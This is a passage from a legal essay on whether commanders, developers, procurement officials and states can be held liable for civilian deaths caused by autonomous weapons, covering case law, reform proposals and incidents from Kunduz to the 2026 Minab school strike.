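If control required an abort button, an army could protect its officers from liability by buying weapons without one. Buchan and Tsagourias sensibly answer that a reasonable commander would not send a weapon where he can neither control it nor predict what it will do. But then the commander is at fault for deciding to launch the weapon, rather than for failing to supervise a subordinate.

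Spadaro distinguishes control over a tool from control over people. A driver controls a car more completely than any general controls an army, but is not the car's superior. She also argues that a commander cannot have effective control over something he can neither punish nor refer to a prosecutor. This second argument goes too far, because the tribunals required the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander can prevent a strike by not deploying the weapon.

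When a human operator launches the weapon, prosecutors do not need this argument, because they can rely on the commander's control over the operator.

Causation, which divided the judges in Bemba's case, is also easier to prove with a machine, because keeping a munition in storage prevents it from hitting anyone, while an order may not change how a brutal platoon behaves.

### What gives a commander reason to know

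If a weapon reports each target before it fires, and one report identifies a civilian target, a court could infer that the commander who received it knew what was about to happen. Buchan and Tsagourias also list warnings that mean he *should* have known: a misidentification during an exercise, a technical report on faulty software, or news coverage of the weapon's erratic behaviour. Failing to install an update that better distinguishes civilian targets could also count against him. They would not excuse him for lacking technical expertise, but they would if the weapon's reports were unintelligible or if it struck within nanoseconds of sending one.

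They were applying the ICC's wording, and the Yugoslavia tribunal's test is harder to meet than the ICC's. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, cite the Blaškić appeal judgment, which said that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough. They conclude that knowing what a system *could* do does not put a commander on notice, and that a machine may act too quickly for there to be any warning before the harm.

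The remark about low risks, however, comes from the part of the judgment on ordering crimes. For superiors, the appeal judges in Strugar's case required only information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. A 2% error rate may not be alarming on an empty road, but it is when 150 civilian lorries are expected. A log showing that the software keeps misreading the same model of lorry would be even more alarming.

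Logs could matter a great deal because, under the Čelebići rule, a warning need only be available to the commander. If a munition automatically sends its records to headquarters, a court might treat the commander as having them even if nobody reads them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI systems can record what information they considered and which options they rejected, often more objectively than human memory does. Such records would be evidence against a commander.

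Others doubt that commanders can foresee enough for the test to work. In the 2025 article *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani warns that "should have known" may lose its meaning if commanders do not understand the systems they deploy. This difficulty is real before a system's first failure. Afterwards, a commander can know that the system destroyed a civilian lorry, for example, without understanding its neural network.

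The warning must also be about a crime. In Krnojelac's case, the appeal judges held that information about beatings was not automatically information about torture. Similarly, a commander who reads a log of software errors learns of a risk of accidents, and learns of a risk of crime only if somebody would commit one by continuing to use the weapon.

### What it means to punish a machine

The statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals require a superior to prevent crimes or "punish the perpetrators", and patching software does not punish anyone. Article 28 is more flexible because it refers to repressing crimes, and the judges at Bemba's trial defined "repress" to include restraining and holding back. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander can satisfy this duty by having the fault corrected or withdrawing the weapon. If the weapon is out of control in an enemy network and he cannot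 reach it, he may even have to warn the enemy.

Spadaro objects that punishment is usually meant for retribution, deterrence, incapacitation or rehabilitation, and that reprogramming a weapon hardly achieves any of these. Some legal systems punish companies, which are not human either, but a fine or the loss of a licence affects the people who run them.

Spadaro's objection is sound. A responsible officer should take these measures, but they prevent another strike rather than punish anyone for the last one. This affects when the commander becomes liable. A commander who knowingly ignores a murder by one of his soldiers has already failed in his duty to punish. After a malfunction there is nobody to punish, so a war crimes court could hold him liable for ignoring it only if the weapon strikes again. He should still investigate, because an apparent malfunction may be the deliberate act of an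 operator or programmer.

A change of commander is also a smaller problem with machines. Under the ruling in Kubura's case, an officer is not liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took over. But a faulty weapon stays faulty under a new commander, and if he reads the incident file and uses the weapon anyway, a court can judge him for the later strike.

### Three versions of the lorry strike

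In the worked example, a commander releases autonomous munitions against an armoured column on a road that also carries 150 civilian lorries, and one munition kills twelve civilians. The facts can be changed to test each element of the doctrine.

In version A, an operator releases the munitions although he knows that the column has gone and only civilian lorries remain. The commander has been warned that the operator plans to do this, but leaves him at his post and takes no action against him afterwards.

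In version B, the software has a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Neither the commander nor the operator knows about it.

Version C begins with the strike in version B. The commander then receives a report that the software misidentified the lorry as an armoured vehicle. He imposes no new limits, and the next day he orders the operator, who has read the same report, to release more munitions. The munitions destroy another lorry.

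The table shows whether the commander is guilty as a superior. "Disputed" marks results on which the cases or the lawyers conflict.

| Rule | A: the operator knows the targets are civilian | B: nobody knows of the fault | C: the commander continues after a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | Disputed. He was warned and did nothing, but the commission described widespread crimes, and this is one attack | Not guilty. His troops committed no crime that he could have discovered | Disputed. The prosecutor's "dangerous instrumentality" argument would cover him, but the commission convicted Yamashita over crimes by troops |
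| Nuremberg generals' cases | Guilty. He knew what was coming and acquiesced | Not guilty. There was no crime and no report of one | Disputed. He counts as knowing the report, but it described an accident. He is guilty only if the second launch was a subordinate's crime |
| Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals | Guilty. He had a clear warning and control over the operator, and neither prevented the crime nor punished it | Not guilty. There was no guilty subordinate and no alarming information | Disputed. He is guilty if the operator's recklessness makes the second launch a crime, as the Galić ruling suggests |
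| Article 28 | Guilty. Removing the operator would very probably have prevented the attack, so he fails even a strict causation test | Not guilty. An active search for information would have found nothing | Disputed. Probably not guilty if the operator only took a risk, but guilty if the wrongful strike itself counts as the crime |

### Why only version C is disputed under most of the rules

Version A is an ordinary command responsibility case with a new weapon. The operator is a subordinate who commits a crime, so it does not matter whether a machine can be a subordinate or commit a crime. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Command Responsibility Under International Humanitarian Law*, Anyebe limits the commander's liability to cases like this, in which a human subordinate uses the weapon unlawfully. The only doubt about the commander's liability comes from the Manila commission's emphasis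 on widespread crimes.

Version B is the accountability gap in the strict sense. Treating the weapon as a subordinate would not close it, because Buchan and Tsagourias would still judge the commander by what a reasonable commander should have known, which in this case is nothing.

Buchan and Tsagourias's theory makes a difference if the commander did not know of the fault because he skipped a test that would have revealed it. If the weapon is a subordinate and its strike is a crime, he could be convicted under Article 28 because he should have known of the fault. Spadaro would acquit him because no subordinate committed a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias would make his negligence punishable as a war crime, although the charge of attacking civilians requires intent. Spadaro considers this unfair because the commander's conviction would far exceed his culpability.

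In version C, Spadaro accepts that the first strike puts both the commander and the operator on notice. To avoid liability, the commander may have to order the weapon out of service until someone corrects it. But the commander is liable as a superior only if the subordinate then commits a crime with the required state of mind. Under the Galić ruling, an operator who launches again despite an unjustified risk may be guilty, so the commander may be liable as his superior.

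At the ICC, an operator's recklessness is probably not enough to establish a crime. If it is not, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for, even if the danger should have been obvious to him. Article 28 sets a low standard for the commander's knowledge, but that does not help the prosecutor unless the operator's state of mind meets the much higher standard in Article 30.

### Whether version C makes the commander a direct perpetrator

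The more natural charge in version C concerns the commander's own order. Buchan and Tsagourias write that a commander who reuses a weapon after learning of its crimes could be charged as a perpetrator or accomplice if it commits more. Coco's *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical, in which a general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants. Under pressure for results, he lets it operate independently in a city, where it destroys a school.

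How much the commander knows after a first strike depends on the details in the report. Suppose the software identified all 200 lorries correctly in testing, then misidentified one of 150 on the road. That is one error in 350. If another 150 lorries pass the next day, the chance of at least one more error is about 35%, assuming errors are independent. The commander knows of a serious risk, but he is far from certain that civilians will die.

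The report might instead explain that the software misreads every lorry carrying long steel pipes. If several of these use the road each day, another strike is practically certain unless he changes something. This case fits well with an argument Coco notes, that a person can have the necessary knowledge when he uses an AI system where it predictably fails.

Under the Galić ruling, the commander could be guilty in either case if the risk was unjustified. A charge of ordering a crime would require that he was aware of a substantial likelihood that the operator would commit it, and lawyers could argue about whether 35% is enough. The ICC would probably acquit him after the vague report. The report about pipes makes a conviction there much more likely, but not certain, because the pre-trial judges in Katanga's case required direct intent.

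If the operator is guilty because he read the report and launched anyway, the commander who read the same report and gave the order is probably guilty too. Command responsibility is more useful against a general higher up who saw the report, gave no order and let the missions continue. Because he launched nothing, prosecutors may be able to hold him liable only through the crimes of the officers below him.

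Some writers do not separate these charges clearly. *War Torts* (Crootof 2016) includes among the "easy cases" a commander who does nothing after learning that someone has used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime. This case is easy because someone has already committed a crime with the weapon, as in version A, whereas the first strike in version C was an accident.

Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, first concludes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons. He later calls it a "key accountability mechanism" because deploying a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects can lead to liability. Both statements can be true if the second refers to the commander's own decision to deploy the weapon, but that is direct responsibility rather than command responsibility.

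### Developers and procurement officials as superiors

Scharf and Bazzy would extend command responsibility to developers, procurement officers and operators. They regard these people as de facto commanders of the software, each controlling a different part of its use. A programmer who chooses the training data and thresholds may influence a strike more than the officer who approves it.

Buchan and Tsagourias accept the weapon as a subordinate but reject most of these proposed superiors. Programmers in the chain of command usually do not decide when to deploy the weapon or what it should attack, and courts have held that influence alone is not effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias allow one rare exception, in which a programmer outside the chain supplies the weapon's operating scenarios and the commander relies on them without question, so that both programmer and commander might control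 the weapon. They exclude manufacturers, other developers and the officials who authorise a weapon for military use.

Their narrower view fits the case law better. The Yugoslavia tribunal refused to convict Delalić on the basis of "substantial influence", and most engineers have at most that much influence over a particular strike. Scharf and Bazzy's approach would also treat both the operator and the general as commanders of the same software, which leaves little of the hierarchy the doctrine depends on.

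A developer can still be a superior in the ordinary way, by controlling other people. Suppose the head of a military software unit learns that one of the unit's programmers has deliberately programmed a munition to target ambulances, and lets the army have it anyway. If the munition destroys an ambulance, the programmer may be guilty of a war crime, and the head of the unit may be guilty as the programmer's superior.

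Spadaro sets out the obstacles to such a case. Prosecutors would have to prove the programmer's state of mind, connect the programmer's work to an armed conflict and show that the work caused the strike. They would also have to show that IHL applied when the programmer did the work, which may be difficult for code written in peacetime. If the head of the unit was a civilian, prosecutors would have to meet Article 28's stricter knowledge test for civilian superiors.

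Procurement officials are less likely to qualify as superiors. An official can reject a weapon or cancel a contract but can't dismiss the contractor's engineers. Musema, the tea-factory director, could at least dismiss the workers who took part in the killings.

In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff (2022) propose "acquisition accountability", under which acquisition officials rather than the commander would be liable for foreseeable violations by a weapon they had approved. An advantage is that these officials see the test data before the weapon reaches the battlefield. The proposal is less suitable for version C, where the commander has learned something after the approval that the officials may not know. If their liability replaced his, he would have less reason to stop using the weapon.

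### Kraska's case for commanders' accountability

James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, argues in *Command Accountability for AI Weapons Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) that there is no accountability gap. In his view, military commanders are always directly and individually accountable for the weapons and tactics their forces use, including weapons with AI. They answer to their military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions. Spadaro observes that this accountability is broader than criminal responsibility because it includes administrative and other measures that do not involve a court.

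The US Navy's treatment of its captains shows how a military can hold commanders accountable without a criminal conviction. In 2017 the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors, while the captain was asleep in his cabin. The Navy removed him from command and charged him with offences that included negligent homicide. It later dropped the charges but formally censured him, and his career suffered.

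Kraska's argument does not close the gap in the strict sense, since it makes nobody in version B guilty of a war crime. It is more useful in version C, where an army could remove the commander, or prosecute him for dereliction of duty if its law allows, without proving that the operator committed a crime or that a machine can be a subordinate.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* treats any accountability gap that remains as an institutional choice. That choice belongs to the commander's own institution, and the victims' families cannot force it to close the gap. The officers who would have to discipline him may also have approved the weapon.

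## Proposals to change the law, 2016–2026

Because an army may choose not to discipline its own commanders, reformers have proposed rules that a court could enforce. Some of these rules would widen commanders' criminal liability, and others would make states or companies pay compensation.

### Dynamic diligence

In 2017 Peter Margulies, an American law professor, proposed extending command responsibility from soldiers to autonomous weapons. Commanders would have a continuing duty, which he called "dynamic diligence", to test the weapon, monitor it in use and adjust it based on the results. Testing before deployment would not be enough, because a weapon may be used in conditions that its testers never tried, and software that keeps learning will change after testing.

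The duty would cover version C of the lorry strike, in which the commander reads that his munitions misidentified a civilian lorry and orders another launch the next day with no new limits. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the operator committed a crime, a requirement that may defeat a case under the ordinary doctrine. The commander in version B would still be innocent, because no reasonable test would have revealed the fault and even a diligent commander could not have prevented the strike.

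Zamani's doubt about "should have known" applies here too, since commanders may not understand the software well enough for the duty to be fair. Margulies proposed staffing the command with people who know the risks. That is reasonable for a large headquarters, where a commander who can't read code can ask specialists for the error rate and follow their advice. A lieutenant with a crate of cheap drones has no such staff, and whoever issued the drones may have failed more seriously.

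Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* considered a rewritten doctrine under which a commander would be liable if the commander had effective control over an autonomous weapon, knew or had reason to know of its propensity to violate international humanitarian law, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the violations. Crootof objected that this is really a crime of negligent deployment. That description fits a commander who never noticed the risk, but not one who saw it and launched the weapon anyway. A legislature could partly meet the objection by making the breach of diligence a separate, lesser offence, so that a careless officer would not be convicted of the same crime as a murderer.

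The duty could also discourage commanders from using the safer weapon. If a commander can be prosecuted for poor monitoring only when he uses the munitions, he may send gunners instead, even if they misidentify twice as many lorries.

### A crime of reckless attack

Ohlin proposed a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians in Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), rather than stretching the word "intentionally" to cover recklessness. The new crime would mark the moral difference between killing people on purpose and taking a risk with their lives, and would leave command responsibility unchanged. Courts would decide case by case what care an attacking force owes. Ohlin was writing about an American gunship crew that mistook a hospital for a building held by insurgents, but he has also argued that many cases against commanders of autonomous weapons will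 depend on whether the commander was reckless.

A reader who replied to the post proposed defining the crime as directing an attack at people who are in fact civilians, while disregarding a grave risk that they are civilians. A companion offence would cover an attacker who disregards a grave risk of causing excessive incidental harm.

Whether a risk is grave depends on how a court measures it. In the lorry example, the chance of at least one mistake is 95% whatever the size of the enemy column, but the share of targets that are civilian is about 3% for the column of 100 vehicles and more than half for the column of three. Only the commander attacking the column of three seems to disregard who is there, so the share of civilian targets is the better measure. The definition does not specify whether a share of 10% or 20% would be grave.

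The new crime would also help prosecutors who rely on command responsibility. In version C, the operator could be guilty of this crime, and Article 28 would then cover a general who should have known and did nothing, without anyone having to treat a munition as a subordinate.

States could enact the offence in national law or add it to the Rome Statute. An amendment that adds a crime binds only the ICC members that accept it, and several leading military powers are not members.

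In the replies to Opinio Juris, a lawyer with long trial experience objected to judging combat in hindsight. If the gunship had found the right building and circled without firing because equipment had failed, soldiers on the ground might have died. This is a good reason for leniency towards a crew under fire, but a weaker one for leniency towards a commander who chose a loose recognition threshold at a desk the day before.

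A publication described by the Asser Institute deals with people who fail to stop an attack already under way, whereas Ohlin's crime concerns people who attack. Under "commission by omission", a doctrine from national criminal law, a person can be responsible for failing to act. The publication applies this doctrine to operators and commanders who do not suspend an indiscriminate attack by an autonomous weapon. This approach interprets the existing treaties rather than creating a new offence. It could apply to an operator who watches the munitions turn towards a school, but it offers little against one whose link to the weapon has failed.

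### Whether to punish negligence

Recklessness does not cover a commander who fails to open a report of a refugee column. Ohlin did not propose a crime of negligent attack, but there are precedents for one. In 1921 a German court at Leipzig convicted an officer of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. *War Torts* also cites Azerbaijan and the Netherlands as states whose law recognizes that war crimes can be committed negligently.

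Crootof nonetheless opposes the idea. Fatal accidents are common in war, and she argues that if negligence were enough to convict both soldiers and their superiors, "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then either bring no cases or choose them for political reasons. She also doubts that states could limit the crime to autonomous weapons, since a careless artillery strike may kill as many people.

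The claim about every commander is exaggerated. American military law already punishes culpably negligent killing, as Crootof notes, and it has not made every officer a criminal. Her worry about selective prosecution is more serious, because an international prosecutor can try only a handful of people and almost any long campaign would produce suspects. A narrower crime might cover only gross negligence. One definition she cites requires that the accused knew of the risk and trusted his precautions to prevent the harm. That definition would exclude the commander with the unopened report, because he was not aware of any risk.

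In *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Drake argues that lowering the mental state required for liability would not solve the problem. She proposes judging the weapons instead of their users, by weighing the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a weapon against its expected military advantage, much as the proportionality rule weighs civilian deaths. If nobody can define the point at which a weapon becomes too autonomous to justify, she would ban further work on such weapons until somebody can. Her proposal would make accountability a condition of having the weapon, but it would not identify anyone a court could try after a strike.

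### War torts

Crootof proposes making states liable for "war torts" instead of looking for a guilty person. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, and she defines a war tort as a serious violation of IHL that makes a state responsible. The same act can be both a war crime and a war tort. For autonomous weapons, she would hold the state strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. The state's only defence would be to show that a victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

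Proposals to hold states responsible for autonomous weapons are partly law already. Pacholska argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility, and Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) interprets the UN's work on these weapons as reaffirming that the state remains responsible for deploying AI in armed conflict. Crootof proposes adding strict liability and a forum for claims.

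She defends strict liability partly on the ground that nobody could trace an accident to one careless programmer or officer. She also wants states to think about how often they use the weapons, not only how carefully. An army whose munitions make fewer mistakes than its gunners may still wrongly hit more lorries if it searches more roads. A careful army would owe nothing for those lorries under a negligence rule but would pay for each one under strict liability.

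A war tort is a violation of IHL, so the definition may not cover a strike that nobody could have foreseen. In her hard case, Crootof assumes that the weapon has committed a serious violation although no person acted intentionally or recklessly. To be sure of covering version B, a treaty would have to define a mistaken strike on civilians as a breach, regardless of what anyone could have known. Michael Reisman, whom she quotes, would go further and compensate civilians whether or not the attack was lawful.

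Limiting strict liability to autonomous weapons also gives armies an incentive to use other weapons, even when those do more harm. Crootof thinks a negligence rule may suit other weapons. An army would then pay for every lorry hit by its autonomous munitions but might owe nothing for those hit by its gunners, even if the gunners hit more.

#### Finding a court

Lieber Institute author Gerald Mako suggests war-tort claims in national courts, but state immunity is the largest practical obstacle to them. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing its courts to hear claims over Nazi war crimes. If immunity covers claims over those crimes, it will also cover claims over a software error.

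Crootof proposes that states waive immunity by treaty or create a special tribunal. She expects little from the International Court of Justice, because only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction when she wrote, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. Governments may have political reasons not to sue each other, and bereaved families can rarely afford to sue, so she also proposes independent officials who would choose cases and bring them on the victims' behalf.

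States would have to consent to Crootof's proposal, and she argues that they might, because they object to moral blame rather than to payment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million over Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting fault. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and early 2007. Crootof adds that if there is no civil remedy after a disaster, the public will demand that someone stand trial, and courts may stretch criminal law to convict that person.

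These payments, however, are weak evidence that states would accept a tribunal. The United States chose what to pay in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it contested the ICJ's jurisdiction in the Flight 655 case. Environmental law, which Crootof discusses, is a closer comparison. States have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

#### Whether money can replace blame

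Human Rights Watch objected to compensation schemes that pay victims without assigning blame. The objection has little force in version B, since nobody deserves punishment and the families would otherwise receive nothing. In version A, where the operator knew that only civilians remained on the road, a government might pay quickly to try to avoid a trial. Crootof does not intend war torts to replace prosecutions for deliberate or reckless attacks, but a treaty would need to specify that payment does not prevent prosecution.

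Compensation will not deter much if the sums are small. An army that budgets a modest amount for each death may treat civilian deaths as a running cost, which criminal law is supposed to prevent. Crootof accepts this difference between compensation and criminal law, quoting the legal scholar John Coffee's remark that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits".

### Developers, manufacturers and buyers

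A Rethinking SLIC post discusses suing the programmer or manufacturer, since civil claims for negligence and strict liability do not require criminal intent. Such suits would first require removing the military contractors' immunities that Human Rights Watch describes. Even without those immunities, a manufacturer that honestly disclosed a 2% error rate and met the army's specification might not have been negligent. Strict liability for defective products would cover more cases, but perhaps not version B, because European product law has generally let a producer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

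In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Dan Kuwali, a Malawian brigadier general and law professor, recommends a "chain of responsibility" that follows the weapon from design to launch. Manufacturers would answer for defects and inadequate safeguards, commanders for deploying the weapon without appropriate human control, and states for failures of regulation and review. Programmers would be responsible if they "intentionally design algorithms that foreseeably violate IHL". That phrase combines two mental states, since a programmer who means the weapon to attack civilians already commits a crime, while one who intentionally writes ordinary code and should have foreseen its failure is at most negligent. Kuwali also does not say which failures would lead to prison and which to damages.

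Mako's proposal, from March 2026, borrows from product liability and divides responsibility among programmers, manufacturers and commanders according to the risks each took on. This suits a civil court, which can split damages 60/40 between two defendants, but a criminal court has to find each accused guilty or not guilty. In 2025 Bo argued that the basic requirements for conduct, mental state and causation in war crimes law need rethinking to avoid misplacing responsibility.

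Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, proposes "procurement responsibility". As *War Torts* describes it, the military or civilian officials who acquire a weapon would answer for objectively foreseeable failures of its legal review and testing. The idea is close to Jenks and Roff's acquisition accountability. Crootof regards Corn's version as criminal negligence too, though her point about accidents in the heat of war hardly applies to officials who have months to examine test results. Corn's rule would not cover cases where the review was sound but a commander ignored its conclusions.

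Strict state liability could be combined with any of these schemes. The state would pay the victims and then recover money from the manufacturer under the purchase contract, so victims' families would not have to find out whose code had failed.

### A duty to keep records

Applying any of these proposals would require evidence, which the army usually holds. Mako wants the law to require logging so that courts can judge whether harm was foreseeable. Kuwali would require logs of design, programming, testing, deployment and operational decisions. Neither specifies a penalty for failing to keep logs, and without one, an officer who fears an investigation may prefer not to keep them.

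A legislature could make it an offence to launch a weapon with its recorder switched off, or to destroy the data afterwards. Commanders need no technical knowledge to obey such a rule, so the fairness objection to dynamic diligence mostly would not apply. The law would have to allow for recorders that are destroyed with the munition or lose their link because of jamming, perhaps by requiring only the records kept at headquarters. Officials could also enforce the duty without a trial, by removing an officer from command or cancelling a supplier's contract. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers such administrative accountability an overlooked alternative to prosecution.

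In a claim against a state, missing records could count against that state. The ICJ held in 1949, in a case about mines in Albanian waters, that a victim state may rely more freely on inference when the other side has exclusive control of the evidence, and a war-torts tribunal could adopt the same approach. In a criminal trial, however, it would be unfair to infer an officer's guilt from a gap in the records that someone else caused. Secrecy is harder to overcome than missing records because an army can keep complete logs and classify them, so a logging law would also have to give an independent investigator access.

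### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Mental state | Forum | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic diligence (Margulies) | Commanders, for unlawful strikes after they failed to test, monitor or adjust the weapon | Knew or should have known of the danger | Courts that apply command responsibility | Faults that diligent testing would miss |
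| Reckless attack (Ohlin) | People who attack civilians by taking an unjustified risk, and through Article 28 their superiors | Recklessness | National courts, or the ICC after an amendment | Negligent attackers and faultless errors |
| Negligent attack | People who carelessly attack civilians | Negligence, or only gross negligence | National courts in the few states that allow it | Faultless errors |
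| War torts (Crootof) | The state, for serious violations of IHL by its weapons | None | A special tribunal, or national courts if states waive immunity | Punishment of individuals, and strikes that breach no rule |
| Procurement responsibility (Corn) | Officials who acquire a weapon, for foreseeable failures of review and testing | Negligence | Criminal courts | Misuse of a properly reviewed weapon |
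| Shared liability (Kuwali, Mako) | Developers, manufacturers, commanders and states, each for their own part | Varies, and often unspecified | National and international courts | Errors with no fault at any stage, unless liability is strict |
| Punishable duty to keep records | Commanders and suppliers, for missing or destroyed logs | Knowledge or negligence, as the law provides | Courts-martial, national courts or administrative bodies | The deaths themselves |

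## What followed real strikes, 2015–2026

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. People made every decision in the attack, and the US military investigated it in detail, so the case is a useful benchmark for how an army treats human error.

### The Kunduz hospital

The attack killed 14 staff, 24 patients and four caretakers, according to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the charity that ran the hospital (Stars and Stripes, 2016). The gunship was supporting American special forces and Afghan troops, and its intended target was an insurgent-held building about 400 metres away.

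American generals described the chain of errors at two press briefings. The crew took off early, without a full briefing or a list of protected sites, and the aircraft's equipment for sending video and messages failed on the way. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the aircraft's systems pointed them to an open field. They looked for a building that fitted the ground force's description and settled on the hospital. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice the match. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the 29-minute attack.

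CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region, published the results of an investigation led by three generals from outside Afghanistan. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. It identified 16 people whose conduct might deserve punishment. One officer lost his command, and others received reprimands, counselling or retraining. The military also made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families.

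No one was criminally charged. The American commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of the personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but CENTCOM said the label "war crimes" is "typically reserved for intentional acts". MSF asked for an independent inquiry and, as Mother Jones (2016) reported, warned that the lack of accountability was unlikely to deter future violations.

CENTCOM's explanation fits the Rome Statute better than it fits the Galić ruling. Under that ruling, a prosecutor could have asked whether the crew consciously took an unjustified risk after their instruments had led them to a field. Commanders could also have considered negligence charges, like those the Navy at first brought against the captain of the *Fitzgerald*, but they used administrative measures.

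Kevin Jon Heller counts the Kunduz strike among the human errors with which autonomous weapons should be compared. The comparison also needs examples involving autonomous weapons, which are scarce.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known possible case of an autonomous strike comes from Libya's civil war. In 2020, forces allied with the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts (2021) reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators.

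The panel did not establish that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, although many news reports treated this as the first such case. The main text of its report describes no particular Kargu-2 attack and attributes no death to one. It also leaves open whether the munitions were working autonomously on any given occasion, and an operator can fly a Kargu-2 manually. Press analysis reproduced by the ICRC applies the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces. In the panel's report, the phrase follows a mention of their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to the loss of those systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise found no certain claim that the weapons had killed anyone. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer denied the drone had attacked targets autonomously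 in Libya.

The panel assessed some other attacks in the war under international humanitarian law, but it discussed the Kargu-2 in its account of arms embargo breaches. Turkey had not given the panel detailed answers about weapons shipments. No one is known to have been investigated or charged over the Kargu-2. But retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, so even a proven autonomous attack on them would not by itself have been a crime.

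### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system. In April 2024 the magazine +972 described it, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90% of them correct. If the sample was representative, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers also said that the army had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant.

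The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, those who approved Lavender after seeing the sample knew more about its errors than an analyst who spent 20 seconds on a name. Their position is much like that of the commander who releases munitions knowing that they misidentify 2% of lorries. The allowance for civilian deaths is a separate question, because the planners would have expected those deaths rather than caused them by mistake. A prosecutor would have to show that the planners knew the toll would be clearly excessive.

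No one is known to have been charged over the use of Lavender. In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly for their alleged responsibility, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians. The judges had enough material to make findings on only two such attacks, and their public summary does not connect either of them with Lavender.

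### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that at least 165 people died, most of them children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran. But the research group Bellingcat identified an American Tomahawk cruise missile from video and satellite images, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

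People had chosen the coordinates, so the missile was not an autonomous weapon as this debate uses the term. American forces did use Maven, an AI decision-support system, to plan strikes in the campaign. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House statement that US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

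The evidence so far points to an outdated record rather than a misjudgement by software. A preliminary military inquiry found that officers drew up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a *New York Times* report that Lawfare cites. Satellite images showed that the school had gained new walls and its own entrance, but a reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

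Maven may still have mattered, because planners who work faster have less time to question a record. If one record in a thousand was as misleading as the one for Minab, 13 of the 13,000 strikes would have hit the wrong kind of place. Anyone who knew the database was unreliable and approved strikes at that pace without extra checks could be accused of recklessness. It is not publicly known whether anyone did.

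Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the attack almost certainly broke the rule on precautions, a breach that is not in itself a war crime. Amnesty International (2026) said that in some circumstances the strike would amount to "recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack" and would have to be investigated as a war crime. Which assessment applies depends largely on what the planners knew.

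The military began a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike. Its findings reached CENTCOM in April, Egypt Independent reports. An official attributed the later delay to years-old failures and several layers of possible mistakes. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By early December there was no sign of the report or of charges against anyone.

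Iran has turned to civil courts. In November, its government said it had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Iranian state television (PressTV, *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack*, 2026). A court in Tehran held a first hearing for the families later that month. State immunity will probably defeat claims against the United States in European courts, and a judgment from Tehran would be hard to enforce.

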